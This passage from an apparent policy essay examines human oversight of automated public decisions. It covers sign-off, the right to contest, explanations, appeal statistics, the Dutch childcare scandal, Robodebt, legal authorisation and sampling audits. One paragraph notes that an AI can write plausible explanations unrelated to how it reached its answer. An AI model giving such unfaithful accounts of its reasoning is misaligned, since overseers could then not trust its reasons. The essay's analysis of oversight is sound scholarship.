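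If officials at the benefit agency caught 40% of the errors, which would be a respectable result, they would still let 3,000 through each year. With 12.5 officials, each would sign an average of 240 wrong decisions a year. If a newspaper reported one of these decisions, the agency could easily blame and discipline the official who signed it, and leave the software and the workload unchanged.

Blame may even make the checking worse. An official who wrongly overrides the software bears the blame alone, while one who approves a bad proposal can also blame the software and everyone else who trusted it, so officials who fear discipline will tend to approve. To avoid this, the agency would have to judge officials on a fair sample of their work, including correct decisions they overturned and errors they missed, and hold whoever set the pace responsible for errors nobody could have caught in 30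 seconds.

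## Review when the affected person objects

The benefit agency could let the software decide claims alone and have an official look only when a claimant objects. A wrongly refused claimant would then have to learn about the decision, get an explanation that shows what went wrong, and object before the deadline. Someone with the power to overturn the refusal would have to review the claim afresh. If the software had made the same mistake in other cases, the agency would have to find and correct those too.

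### Why the chance to object matters

Philip Pettit, the neo-republican whose idea of domination came up earlier, thinks elections give people only part of the control they need over government, because a majority can use its votes to oppress a minority. He thinks citizens also need institutions that let them contest decisions, including popular ones, as Democratic Audit's *Taking democracy seriously demands that we identify and address the danger* (2014) explains. Pettit's *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (2004) accordingly describes a democracy with two dimensions. In other work, he compares voters to authors and objectors to editors, who can send back a text they didn't write.

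Pettit wants decisions to be made on grounds that people can dispute, with a way to dispute them and an impartial forum that will respond. This right to contest does not let claimants cancel a refusal just by complaining, because the agency could then never refuse anyone. The right can also benefit people who never object, because an agency that may have to defend any refusal has less power to act at will. It has this effect only if people know about the right and have a real chance of winning.

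The legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue for a right to contest significant AI decisions, including those made by private companies. Proposals in the United States have mostly relied on audits and impact assessments of whole systems, and Kaminski and Urban think individuals also need a right to challenge decisions about them. Being able to challenge a decision that seriously affects you is a core part of the rule of law, and they see no reason to give that up just because a machine made the decision. They accept that AI decisions can be hard to explain and that hearing challenges will reduce the savings from automation.

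Existing schemes for handling disputes in bulk differ in what happens while a dispute is pending. Under a US law on credit card bills, the card company must investigate a disputed charge by a deadline and can't collect the money in the meantime. Under the US copyright scheme for websites, the site usually takes the disputed material down first and hears from the person who posted it later. A benefit claimant would much prefer the credit card model, since someone who waits three months for a review without any money may lose their home before they win.

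A right to contest mostly addresses how an agency uses its power. It presupposes that the agency was entitled to decide and that its decision could be wrong by some standard. Winning an appeal doesn't authorise software that parliament never approved. If the law itself is harsh, a careful reviewer will uphold a harsh refusal. Pettit would let people contest the law as well, but data protection law mainly gives people rights concerning the decision in their own case.

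### An explanation that a claimant can use

The safeguards for automated decisions described earlier come from Article 22(3) of the EU GDPR and Article 22C of the UK GDPR. Both provisions leave human intervention to the organisation that made the decision, so neither guarantees an independent reviewer. Experts told Dutch parliamentarians that the proposed amendments to the EU's safeguards go beyond the technical simplification they are supposed to be (Staten-Generaal, 2026).

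In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on how companies must explain automated decisions. An Austrian phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the court's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), Dun & Bradstreet had to describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer could understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough. It might be appropriate to say how different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy has to show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

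Suppose the benefit agency tells a claimant, "You would have qualified if your monthly income had been $150 lower." This is true, but it doesn't help the claimant find a mistake. A better letter would say that the limit is $1,300, that the software calculated an income of $1,450, and that this included a $200 transfer from the claimant's sister. The claimant could then reply that the sister was repaying a loan. Without the $200, the claimant's income is $1,250, and they qualify.

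Telling people what would have changed the result can be very useful when the software used information it shouldn't have. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) describes a Finnish man who asked why software had refused him a loan. He learned that he would have got it if he had been a woman, or if his mother tongue had been Swedish.

Metikoš (2025), in *A Procedural Sedative*, thinks the Dun & Bradstreet ruling could still leave people less able to challenge decisions. Some techniques can produce several contradictory explanations of the same model, and the organisation has an interest in choosing one that calms people down. Because the ruling excludes material too technical for a lay person, outside experts may be unable to check which explanation is right. Metikoš also expects companies to use the trade-secret procedure to delay,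 since regulators are already overloaded. For high-stakes decisions, he prefers simpler models that people can interpret directly.

The Dutch data protection authority's draft guidance of April 2026 addresses some of these worries. It calls for a general explanation, usually before the decision, and a specific one on request. Hogan Lovells reports that the specific explanation has to include the data used, the weight of each factor and any intermediate scores. Organisations normally have a month to answer, or up to three if the request is complex. The authority doubts that any current technique can adequately explain the most opaque models, so an organisation must work out whether it can meet its duties before using one. It also may not ask a language model to explain its own decision and pass on the answer, because the model cannot inspect its own parameters or training.

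Even a perfect explanation only helps the claimant make a good objection. Mike (2026) concludes that explanation techniques are legally necessary for contesting decisions but insufficient without safeguards such as genuine human oversight.

### How many mistakes objections correct

Suppose 4,000 of the agency's 5,000 yearly mistakes go against claimants and the other 1,000 are in their favour. If 10% of the wronged claimants object and 80% of those win, the agency corrects 320 decisions. The other 3,680 mistakes against claimants, or 92% of them, stand. The 1,000 mistakes in claimants' favour also stand, because nobody objects to those.

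Better reviewers would help little. Even if every wronged claimant who objected won, 90% of the mistakes against claimants would stand. To correct half of the mistakes at an 80% success rate, the agency would need 62.5% of wronged claimants to object.

Review on request does use officials' time well, though. Suppose the agency also refuses 26,000 claims correctly, and 5% of those claimants object. Reviewers would have 1,700 objections, 400 of them justified, which would take 850 hours at half an hour each. If they wrongly granted 2% of the unjustified ones, they would add 26 errors, leaving a net 294 prevented, at about three hours per error prevented. Sign-off took 250 hours per error prevented in the earlier example. Review takes less of officials' time because claimants do much of the work of separating wrong refusals from correct ones, which takes them time and causes them worry that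 the agency's accounts don't record.

Real appeal figures look fairly similar. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans within Medicare, the US health programme that mainly covers people over 65, and they often require approval before a treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from a health policy research organisation, counts 4.1 million requests that insurers denied in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers reversed 80.7% of those at least partly. Appeals therefore changed about 9% of all denials. (Insurers use AI to review some requests, but the figures don't separate automated denials from others.)

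KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has newer figures from the largest insurers, which did not have to publish how many appeals they received.

| Programme | Year | Share of denials appealed | Share of appealed denials overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, largest insurers | 2025 | Not published | 67% |
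| Medicaid managed care, for people on low incomes | 2025 | Not published | 47% |
| Affordable Care Act marketplace plans | 2025 | Not published | 43% |
| Traditional Medicare, run by the government | 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% |

The drop from 80.7% to 67% may not be real, because the 2025 figure covers only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests, and KFF weighted it by enrolment. Reversal rates also vary widely among insurers. In 2025 Centene reversed more than 90% of its appealed Medicare Advantage denials, while Kaiser Permanente reversed 40%.

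A reversed denial may have been correct when it was made, since the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor sent with the appeal. The share of unappealed denials in 2024 that were reversible was also probably lower than the 80.7% overturned on appeal, because people presumably appeal their strongest cases. But even if only a fifth were reversible, that would be about 726,000 denials, nearly twice the roughly 380,000 that appeals overturned.

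### People who don't object

A survey for the Dutch data protection authority suggests that agencies are often wrong to treat silence as acceptance. PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* (2026) reports that 37% of the 1,480 respondents didn't know they had a right to human intervention. Nearly a fifth said an organisation had made a decision against them that it couldn't explain, and 39% of that group hadn't complained to anyone. Of those who hadn't complained, 31% said they didn't know they could, 27% said they didn't know where or how, and only 20% said the matter wasn't serious enough.

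These decisions weren't necessarily automated. The respondents also came from an online citizens' panel, and only 15% of those invited completed the survey, so the general public may well complain less than the respondents did.

Some people never learn that a decision was made, so they can't object to it. Uber's drivers got no warning, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), but they could tell that their accounts had stopped working. One of the survey's scenarios was based on the real case of Jason, who was looking for social housing. Software had miscalculated his income and excluded him from viewings, and he found out only by asking for his data. When the researchers described a similar situation, only 36% of respondents thought an algorithm was probably behind it.

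On Pettit's view, someone who understands a refusal and could challenge it, but chooses not to, still has some control over the agency, while someone who doesn't know they can challenge it has none. Neither of them objects, so the agency's objection rate doesn't distinguish between them.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

People can also object for years without success. The Dutch tax office wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, stopped their childcare benefits and demanded the money back. NL Times (2026) describes the financial trouble, divorces and loss of custody that followed. Software helped select people for checks, but officials and judges were heavily involved in the later decisions, so the scandal is better evidence about objections than about automation.

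When parents went to court, judges applied the same "all or nothing" rule as the tax office. Under this rule, a parent who had received €10,000 and couldn't account for €500 of childcare costs could have to repay the full €10,000. A judge who accepted the rule would uphold the debt even after checking the sums correctly. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, abandoned the rule in October 2019, in rulings covered by the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice*. A later parliamentary inquiry found that the court had kept approving the rule even after its disastrous consequences were known, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

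The court apologised in 2021, and its administrative law chairman said, "We should have offered these parents better legal protection" (DutchNews, *Highest Dutch court apologises to childcare benefit scandal victims*, 2021). That year parliament also asked the Venice Commission (2021), a Council of Europe advisory body on constitutional law, whether Dutch administrative law gave citizens enough protection. The parents had a forum, but for a long time it didn't respond as Pettit's theory requires.

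The parents also lacked explanations. Universiteit Leiden's *Parents in Dutch child benefits affair penalised again* (2026) reports that the tax office was still withholding documents about why it had accused parents of wilful misconduct or gross negligence. Without these documents, lawyers struggle to help the parents and courts can't consider all the facts.

The compensation process also produced a backlog of objections. By September 2024 the benefits agency had received about 12,000 and settled only 3,600, according to Universiteit Leiden's *Outcry over unorthodox measures* (2024). The agency proposed one-off payments of €5,000 to deal with the backlog. Two years earlier, DutchNews' *Childcare benefits scandal victims ‘unlikely to get priority without lawyer’* (2022) had reported that a staff shortage would probably mean parents who took legal action were dealt with first.

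### When the reviewer relies on the same system

A reviewer can be independent of the agency and still depend on its information, as the Dutch judges did. For example, an employer's payroll record might list a claimant's yearly bonus as monthly pay, leading the software to refuse the claim. If the claimant objects and the reviewer runs the claim through the software again, it will be refused again. A program from another supplier will repeat the mistake if it reads the same record. A reviewer who looks at the payslips or phones the employer can find the error.

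The 80% success rate in the example therefore assumes that reviewers look at what claimants send them. If they mostly checked the software's result against the software's own data, and only 20% of the wronged objectors won, the agency would correct 80 decisions a year and leave 3,920 standing. People might then take the low reversal rate as evidence that the software was accurate.

### Automatic referral and similar cases

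Automatic referral would make review depend less on people's persistence. Medicare Advantage already has a limited version, in which a case goes automatically to an independent reviewer if the insurer upholds its own denial on appeal. The inspector general of the US health department has suggested that this gives insurers a reason to review the first appeal more carefully. That may partly explain why Medicare Advantage insurers reverse more denials than insurers in Medicaid managed care and the marketplace, which have no automatic referral. But patients still have to make the first appeal themselves, and few do.

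The benefit agency could send some refusals to reviewers before anyone objects. Claimants with irregular earnings account for 2,300 of its 5,000 mistakes. If they account for the same share of the mistakes that go against claimants, that is 1,840 mistakes. Reviewers who caught 40% of these would correct 736, more than twice as many as objections did. They should phone the claimants to get the new facts that people usually provide when they object. Everyone else would still need to be able to object, since software can't pick out every unusual claim.

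A duty to reopen similar cases would let one successful objection correct the same error for other people. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out that a challenge to one decision can uncover a systemic error. Suppose an agency's software wrongly counts loan repayments as income and refuses 600 people because of it. Sixty object and 48 win. The agency could pay those 48, leave the other 552 refusals in place and keep using the faulty rule, unless a duty to reopen required it to fix the rule and recalculate all 600 claims. Finding the affected claims should be easier than searching paper files, provided the agency recorded why the software refused each one.

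Some faults don't show up in any individual objection. A claimant can't tell from their own file that the agency checks people of their nationality more often. In November 2026 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax office fell short on ten of the twelve points checked, and criticised the use of algorithms and discrimination, among other things, according to Nieuws.nl's *Belastingdienst schendt privacyregels, oordeelt AP* (2026). *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes group rights to contest AI systems. A claimants' organisation with such a right could challenge the loan-repayment rule on behalf of all 600 people, including those who didn't know why the agency had refused them. Lawmakers would have to decide which organisations may represent which people.

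Correcting cases in bulk can go wrong too. The Dutch government expected to compensate several thousand parents and ended up paying 44,000. According to a newspaper's sources cited by NL Times, at least 20,000 of them weren't victims, and senior officials and politicians ignored warnings about this. At the minimum of €30,000 each, payments to those 20,000 would total at least €600 million. The benefit agency's 600 claims are simpler, because it can recalculate them from bank records it already has. Where the records don't show who was wronged, an agency has to choose between paying some people it owes nothing and making the people it owes wait while it checks.

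## Authorising and supervising the system instead of each decision

Some writers think most human oversight should consist of authorising a system in advance and supervising it as a whole, instead of having an official approve each claim. For example, an agency that found a faulty rule would correct the rule and recalculate the 600 claims it affected.

Governments already work like this to some extent, since ministers personally make very few of the decisions that go out in their name.

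### From minister to official to computer

In 1943 the owners of an English food factory went to court over the wartime government's takeover of their building. The minister held this power, but a civil servant had handled the matter and signed the order. The Court of Appeal upheld the order in *Carltona v Commissioners of Works*. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have too many functions to attend to each one themselves, so a decision an official makes under a minister's authority counts as the minister's own. Parliament can hold the minister to account for that decision, and for leaving it to someone too junior.

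Lawyers distinguish this "Carltona principle" from delegation, in which the person who receives a power exercises it as their own. Under Carltona, the power stays with the minister and the official acts as the minister. The benefit agency's officials could decide all 100,000 claims under this principle without the minister seeing any of them.

Lord Greene's reasoning may not extend to software, even though a minister sees no more of an official's decisions than of a program's. He was talking about responsible officials, who can notice that a case is odd and take it to a superior, and whom the minister can discipline. Some legislatures have avoided the question by passing laws that let a computer decide. In the UK, section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make the minister's benefit decisions if one of the minister's officers is responsible for its operation.

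Australia has many such laws. *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (Huggins, 2018) cites a 2017 count of 29 provisions across 11 federal agencies. *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026) reports that there were 46 by 2024 and that Parliament had added them piecemeal, often without safeguards.

The office that drafts Australia's federal laws now tells agencies that a computer needs express legislative authority to make an official decision. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) also says that the law must nominate a person, by position or title, who has ultimate responsibility. The law then usually treats the computer's decisions as that person's own. The nominee is typically a minister or the head of an agency, who may legally have made 100,000 decisions without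 seeing any of them. Carltona already allowed this when officials made the decisions, but a minister could ask those officials to explain their reasoning.

### Germany's rule and an Australian tax bill

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act has set a general rule for fully automated official decisions. A legal provision must allow the automation, and the decision must involve neither discretion nor what German lawyers call a margin of assessment. An agency has discretion if by law it "may" waive a debt in cases of hardship, but not if it "must" pay anyone below an income limit. It has a margin of assessment when the law uses a standard whose application courts largely leave to the agency, such as a candidate's aptitude for a post.

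A similar rule in Germany's social code, section 31a of the tenth book, lets a benefit agency use software to decide a case unless something about it calls for an official. The agency must also consider relevant facts that the claimant supplies and the automated process would miss. Under this rule, if the amputee whose assessor recorded no foot problems had mentioned the amputation on the form, the agency would have had to consider it.

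Section 35a sets no standard for the software's accuracy. It also doesn't rule out automating some choices that look like judgement. "Regular income" is vague, but German courts usually decide for themselves what a vague term means, so applying it doesn't normally involve a margin of assessment. If a law permitted automation, software could apply a programmer's reading of "regular income" until someone challenged it in court.

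An Australian court took a very different approach in a case about a computer-generated letter. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the tax office to waive the interest. A tax officer keyed some details into a template, and the computer produced a letter agreeing to accept A$839,115.43, including interest. The officer never read it. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed the money and paid on time, but the tax office later told him he still owed most of the interest.

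In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges ruled for the tax office. They agreed that the letter naturally meant the payment would settle everything. But they held that to decide to waive interest, an officer must reach a conclusion through a mental process and express it outwardly, and this officer had reached no conclusion about the interest. He had wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to waive so much. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal.

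The German rule applies before a system runs and depends on what the law permits and the kind of decision involved, whereas the *Pintarich* test looks back at whether anyone thought about the case. In *Pintarich*, requiring a human mind protected the agency instead of the citizen, because the agency could disown its own letter while Pintarich still had to repay the bank.

Justice Kerr, dissenting, compared the letter to one that an official dictates, a typist gets wrong, and the official signs without checking, which would still be a decision. He thought the law had to accept that all or part of a decision can now happen "independently of human mental input". The majority expected such cases to be rare. Kerr doubted it, and so does Huggins, because agencies already rely on automated systems to make decisions in bulk.

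The majority's reasoning creates a problem for sign-off. Suppose an official at the benefit agency approves a payment after 30 seconds without thinking about whether the claimant is entitled to it. If the agency later wanted the money back, it could try to argue that nobody had decided to pay. The majority said that an agency would normally need evidence for such an argument, and that the test might not apply to every issue. A law that treats the computer's output as a named official's decision would presumably avoid the problem, because the claimant could rely on the letter whatever anyone was thinking.

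### Robodebt's missing authority

Robodebt, the Australian scheme of automated debt notices, went wrong at an earlier stage, because no law allowed the calculation it relied on. The software took someone's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported. But the law based benefits on what people had actually earned in each fortnight.

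Suppose someone was unemployed for 13 fortnights, reported no income and claimed benefits, then found a job and earned $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights of the year. They earned $26,000 over the year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. The software would treat them as having hidden $1,000 of income in every fortnight they were on benefits, although they had reported everything correctly. To clear the supposed debt, they would have to find payslips that might be years old.

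The cabinet had approved the plan for Robodebt in 2015 on the understanding that it needed no new legislation, although government lawyers had advised otherwise. Elected ministers had therefore authorised the scheme politically, but they had no power to change the legal rules for calculating benefits. Having an official sign each notice wouldn't have made the scheme lawful, because averaging the income by hand would have been just as unlawful. The officials might have noticed that the debts were absurd, but they would still have had to persuade someone with the power to stop the scheme.

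A Royal Commission recommended in 2023 that Australia consider one legal framework for automation across government. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that the government still hasn't committed to such safeguards. A private member's bill from the independent MP Kate Chaney would require human oversight of high-risk automated decisions, with power to override them, and would provide a right to a fast review.

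### What a general permission leaves open

A law that reads "the agency may use software to decide claims" establishes who may decide but leaves much of the method unspecified. Suppose the software scores each claim by how likely the claimant is to be ineligible, and refuses claims above a cut-off. With a low cut-off, it wrongly refuses 4,000 people a year and wrongly pays 1,000. A higher cut-off would refuse fewer eligible claimants, but also fewer ineligible ones.

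| | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful payments | Total errors | Total if a wrongful refusal counts three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low cut-off | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 13,000 |
| High cut-off | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |

An engineer told to make the software as accurate as possible would choose the low cut-off. Someone who thought a wrongful refusal three times as bad as a wrongful payment would choose the high one, even though it lowers accuracy from 95% to 94%. Under the high cut-off, 5,000 more people get paid each year, 2,000 of them rightly and 3,000 wrongly. Parliament never voted on which cut-off to use, and the engineer may not have realised there was a choice to make.

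Suppliers, who are even further from the people affected, may make the choice. In *Automated Public Decision-Making and Democratic Legitimacy*, Erman expects a handful of multinational companies to build most public-sector AI for a world market, while agencies use it under their own laws and in very different conditions. The cut-off could then be a default that the supplier chose with another country's claimants in mind. Erman thinks that transparent rule-based software may be enough for routine decisions, but that governments can't fully delegate complex or discretionary ones to machine learning without losing democratic legitimacy.

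Parliament can't set every number in a program, and would do it badly if it tried. But it could decide how much worse a wrongful refusal is than a wrongful payment, and require the minister to publish the cut-off and the resulting error rates. Any later change to the cut-off should go through the same process. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes a similar rule for US agencies, requiring a new public process when an update to an AI system amounts to amending the rule the system applies.

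As introduced in May 2026, an Australian government bill gave a much wider permission to automate decisions in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for people with disabilities. The bill allowed automation even when a decision called for discretion or evaluative judgement, and it let the minister add any provision of the scheme's law to the list of provisions open to automation. Brennan and colleagues knew of no precedent in Australian law for such a broad permission.

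The government said it couldn't list everything in the bill because it might still be designing some of the systems. Brennan and colleagues reply that whether automation is appropriate depends largely on whether the system demonstrably works, so Parliament shouldn't approve a use that the government can't yet show to be sound. That seems right, and it applies to any authorisation given before there is evidence that the system works.

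Parliament passed the bill on 19 August, according to the NDIS Commission's *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026*. The last changes in the Senate concerned other matters, including safeguards for debts. The Australian Department of Health's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) says the scheme must tell participants that they have a debt and why, and give them 28 days to respond. abilityNEWS reports that the welfare council ACOSS still fears that automating discretion could repeat the conditions that produced Robodebt.

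### Approval that depends on evidence

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and found that they rely on people to do things that research suggests people can't do reliably. He also thinks human oversight can help agencies avoid blame for flawed algorithms. He proposes replacing trust in individual overseers with institutional oversight in two stages. First, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and give evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public or its representatives would then have to review and approve that justification before the agency could adopt the system.

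The benefit agency would have had to publish its trial, in which officials added more errors than they removed when they overrode the software. It could then no longer have claimed that their sign-off was a safeguard, and would have had to find a better use for the officials or show that the software was good enough without them.

Green's proposal puts the burden of proof in the right place, but the agency that wants the software also produces most of the evidence. Officials may take more care in a trial than they will with a queue of 400 claims. Approval is also based on how the system worked at the time, which is weak evidence of how it will work after the supplier updates it or the economy changes.

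Johann Laux's *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) starts from the possibility that overseers will fail. Democracies hold elections, divide powers and let courts intervene because they don't assume that officials are good, and Laux wants oversight of AI to follow the same logic. He proposes six principles: overseers should justify their decisions, hold their mandates for limited periods, decide collectively, have limited powers, answer to courts and others, and work transparently.

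At the benefit agency, the team that checks the software might report to an auditor outside the ministry, publish its reasons for letting the software continue, and change its members every few years. Permission to use the software could also expire after two years unless parliament renewed it. An expiry date would help most when nobody wants to admit a mistake, because the government would have to defend the system to keep it. Normally, critics have to force the government to act.

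Laux's principles are a useful addition to Green's, because institutions have interests too. The Australian government expected large savings from Robodebt, and the departments running it had little reason to look for evidence that the debts were wrong. But if distrust means that every overseer needs another overseer, officials may spend more time documenting the checks than making them.

### Lessons from American administrative law

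Legislatures have long had to control bodies that know more than they do. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws on this experience to suggest rules for delegating decisions to AI. US agencies are usually more expert than the Congress that creates them and the courts that review them. They may also drift from their public purpose, for example by becoming too close to the industry they regulate. People who delegate decisions to a capable AI face both problems.

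American law limits what Congress may delegate to agencies. Congress has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide it, and must say so explicitly if it wants the agency to settle a question of major importance. Caputo suggests that delegations to AI should likewise have specific and limited purposes. On some matters, such as the rules for using autonomous AI in the military, people might make the decisions themselves or closely direct the AI.

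Courts then check the process. In "hard look" review, judges ask whether the agency considered the relevant evidence and gave a reasoned explanation, even if they can't tell whether its technical conclusion is correct. The reasons have to be the agency's real ones, not a justification it invented later. If the benefit agency lowered its cut-off, a court could ask whether it had looked at the effect on people with irregular earnings, without deciding which cut-off was best.

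Before making a rule, agencies generally have to publish a proposal and respond to public comments. This can improve the rule as well as its legitimacy, because the people it affects often know things that the agency doesn't. Claimants could have told a programmer that a transfer from a sister is sometimes a loan repayment.

Caputo's examples come from AI companies rather than benefit offices. An AI could do the research to set the level of capability at which a model needs a full risk evaluation, and an accountable person would accept or reject the result. It could also decide where to send the people who test models for dangerous behaviour, explaining its choices and getting a person's approval only for very large changes. This would reserve human approval for the choices that matter most, which is a much better use of it than having people click through every decision.

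The requirement to give real reasons is the hardest to apply to AI, because an AI can write a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Caputo hopes that research into the inner workings of AI systems might eventually make us surer of their reasons than we can be of an official's. Until then, hard look review is better suited to the people who chose the system, its data and its cut-off, because a court can ask them for the documents they had at the time.

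Too much process can also obstruct decisions. In his later article, Caputo describes how changing one number in the US standard for fine-particle air pollution took three years and involved 700,000 comments and a 200-page preamble. Federal agencies have reported more than 3,600 uses of AI, and few of them could go through a similar process.

Caputo therefore wants agencies to keep a dossier on each system, recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards. One audit can cover many decisions, so the work of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of decisions. How much a court can learn from an audit depends on how the auditors choose their cases.

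### What 400 claims can show

Suppose auditors at the benefit agency pick 400 of the year's 100,000 claims at random and decide each one afresh. At 15 minutes a claim, this takes 100 hours, compared with 25,000 hours for signing off every claim at the same pace. If they find 20 errors, their estimate of the error rate is 5%. The usual margin of error for an estimate *p* from *n* cases is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

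which comes to about 2.1 percentage points here. The auditors can be fairly confident that the true rate is between roughly 3% and 7%.

The number of claims in the system hardly affects this margin, so a sample of 400 cases would give almost the same precision in a country with ten million claims. But halving the margin takes four times as many cases, or 400 hours of auditing. If the agency audits 400 claims every month, at 1,200 hours a year, it will probably notice if a bad update doubles the error rate to 10%. It could easily miss a rise from 5% to 6%, which would mean 1,000 more wrong decisions a year.

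A random sample is also poor at finding problems in small groups. Suppose 2% of claimants live in hostels, and the software gets a quarter of their claims wrong because they share an address with strangers. The sample of 400 will include about eight of their claims. There is a 10% chance that all eight decisions will be correct and the auditors will see nothing wrong. If they find the expected two errors, the group's true error rate could still be anywhere from about 3% to 65%.

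The agency therefore has to sample such groups separately. Sampling another 400 cases from the 2,000 hostel residents alone would put the group's error rate between roughly 21% and 29%. This takes another 100 hours per group, and the agency has to identify the group first. It can use complaints and information from claimants' organisations to decide which groups to check.

Auditors should also report the error rate for refusals separately from the rate for payments, because the overall rate of 5% doesn't show how much the two differ. The agency refuses 30,000 claims a year and gets 4,000 of those wrong, so more than 13% of its refusals are mistaken, compared with 1.4% of its payments.

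All of this assumes the auditors are right. In the agency's trial, officials working alone got 8% of claims wrong. If the auditors did no better, and their mistakes were independent of the software's, they would disagree with it on about 12% of claims and report an error rate more than twice the real one. If they saw the software's answer first, they might agree with its mistakes and report too few errors. A sound audit would have two experienced people decide each claim separately, without seeing the software's answer, and phone the claimant where necessary. If each person spent an hour on each claim, auditing 400 claims would take 800 hours, still only about 3% of the time needed for sign-off.

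Audits can find faults on a scale that no single case would reveal. Brennan and colleagues cite a review by Australia's National Audit Office, which estimated that the system for calculating pension payments had underpaid pensioners by A$1.33 billion and overpaid them by A$3.67 billion between July 2021 and June 2024. They also mention a 2025 finding by the Commonwealth Ombudsman that the employment department had unlawfully cancelled jobseekers' payments. The report's title refers to what happens "when the law is changed but the system isn't". Auditors would miss that fault if they checked only whether the software still worked as designed.

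### Whether anyone can switch it off

An audit is useful only if someone can act on it. Suppose an update raises the software's error rate to 15%, so that it wrongly decides 60 of the 400 claims it handles each day. A senior official has the legal power to suspend it. But deciding a claim by hand takes an hour, and the agency has kept only ten officials who can do it, enough for 80 claims a day. The other 320 claimants would get no decision, and after 20 working days 6,400 people would be waiting. The senior official may well conclude that 60 wrong decisions a day are the lesser evil. By keeping so few staff who can decide claims, the agency has made the power to suspend the software impractical to use.

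To use the power in practice, the agency needs a tested fallback. It could return to the previous version of the software, or make provisional payments while people wait. It could also suspend only the refusals, so that the software goes on paying claims and officials decide the rest. At the usual rate of 120 refusals a day, that would take 15 officials, compared with the 50 needed to decide every claim. Suspending only the refusals wouldn't work if the update had caused wrongful payments, so the agency would need more than one plan.

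Supervision also requires staff who still know the work. Officials who have only monitored the system can't take over 120 difficult claims at short notice. Polish doctors' detection rates fell after their clinics adopted AI, which suggests that even experts may lose skills they stop using. Auditing could help, because people who decide sample claims from scratch get regular practice. An agency could rotate its officials through the audit team for this reason alone.

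And it needs a named official with the responsibility and the means to suspend the system. The NDIS bill, as introduced, shows how naming someone can go wrong. It let the scheme's chief executive replace a computer's decision with a better one, but barred the chief executive from passing that power to staff. Brennan and colleagues predicted that few errors would therefore reach the only person able to correct them, and pointed out that the bill didn't oblige the chief executive to consider every request.

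It makes more sense to give one official the power to suspend a whole system than the power to correct single cases. But that official will be under pressure to keep the system running, particularly if a minister has promised savings. The agency could set a limit in advance, for example that automated refusals stop if an audit finds more than 20% of them wrong. The official could still suspend the system sooner, but would have to justify publicly continuing past the limit.

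### What supervision owes the person it fails

Someone the software has wrongly refused might object that the agency owes each claimant a correct decision, and that treating claimants well on average doesn't fulfil that duty. Even with monthly audits, the auditors would check only 4,800 of the year's 100,000 claims and find about 240 of the 5,000 wrong decisions. The agency would report the rest only as part of an acceptable error rate.

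Supervising the system isn't enough on its own. People who are wronged still need a way to object and get their money, and the agency should correct every similar case that an audit uncovers. But having officials sign off on each decision doesn't ensure that every claimant gets a correct one either, since officials miss many of the software's errors. Replacing sign-off with monthly audits at 15 minutes a claim would free 23,800 hours a year, more than enough to spend half an hour checking each of the 30,000 refusals.

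Defenders of supervision can also argue that every claimant had reason to accept the system beforehand, because nobody knew whose claim it would get wrong and everyone had a better chance of a correct decision than with officials alone. People accept vaccines that harm a few recipients on similar grounds, provided those few get treatment and compensation.

This defence works only if the risk was a good one for each person. The hostel residents had a one in four chance of a wrong decision, and anyone who had audited their claims would have known it. The agency can't justify that to them by citing the software's 95% overall accuracy. It would have to improve the software's handling of their claims or, if officials do better with such claims, have officials decide them. At an hour each, the residents' 2,000 claims would take one official a year.

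## Which forms of human involvement the public accepts

A benefit agency could audit its software every month and settle objections quickly, and claimants might still think a computer should not decide their claims. Researchers usually study such beliefs, known as perceived legitimacy, by describing a decision to people, varying who or what makes it, and asking how fair or legitimate it seems.

### Adding a person to the software

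In April 2019, Starke and Lünich asked 572 members of a German online panel about the EU's annual budget (*Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*). Everyone saw the same pie chart of spending, but one group read that EU politicians decided the budget, another that AI decided it alone, and a third that AI proposed it and politicians passed it.

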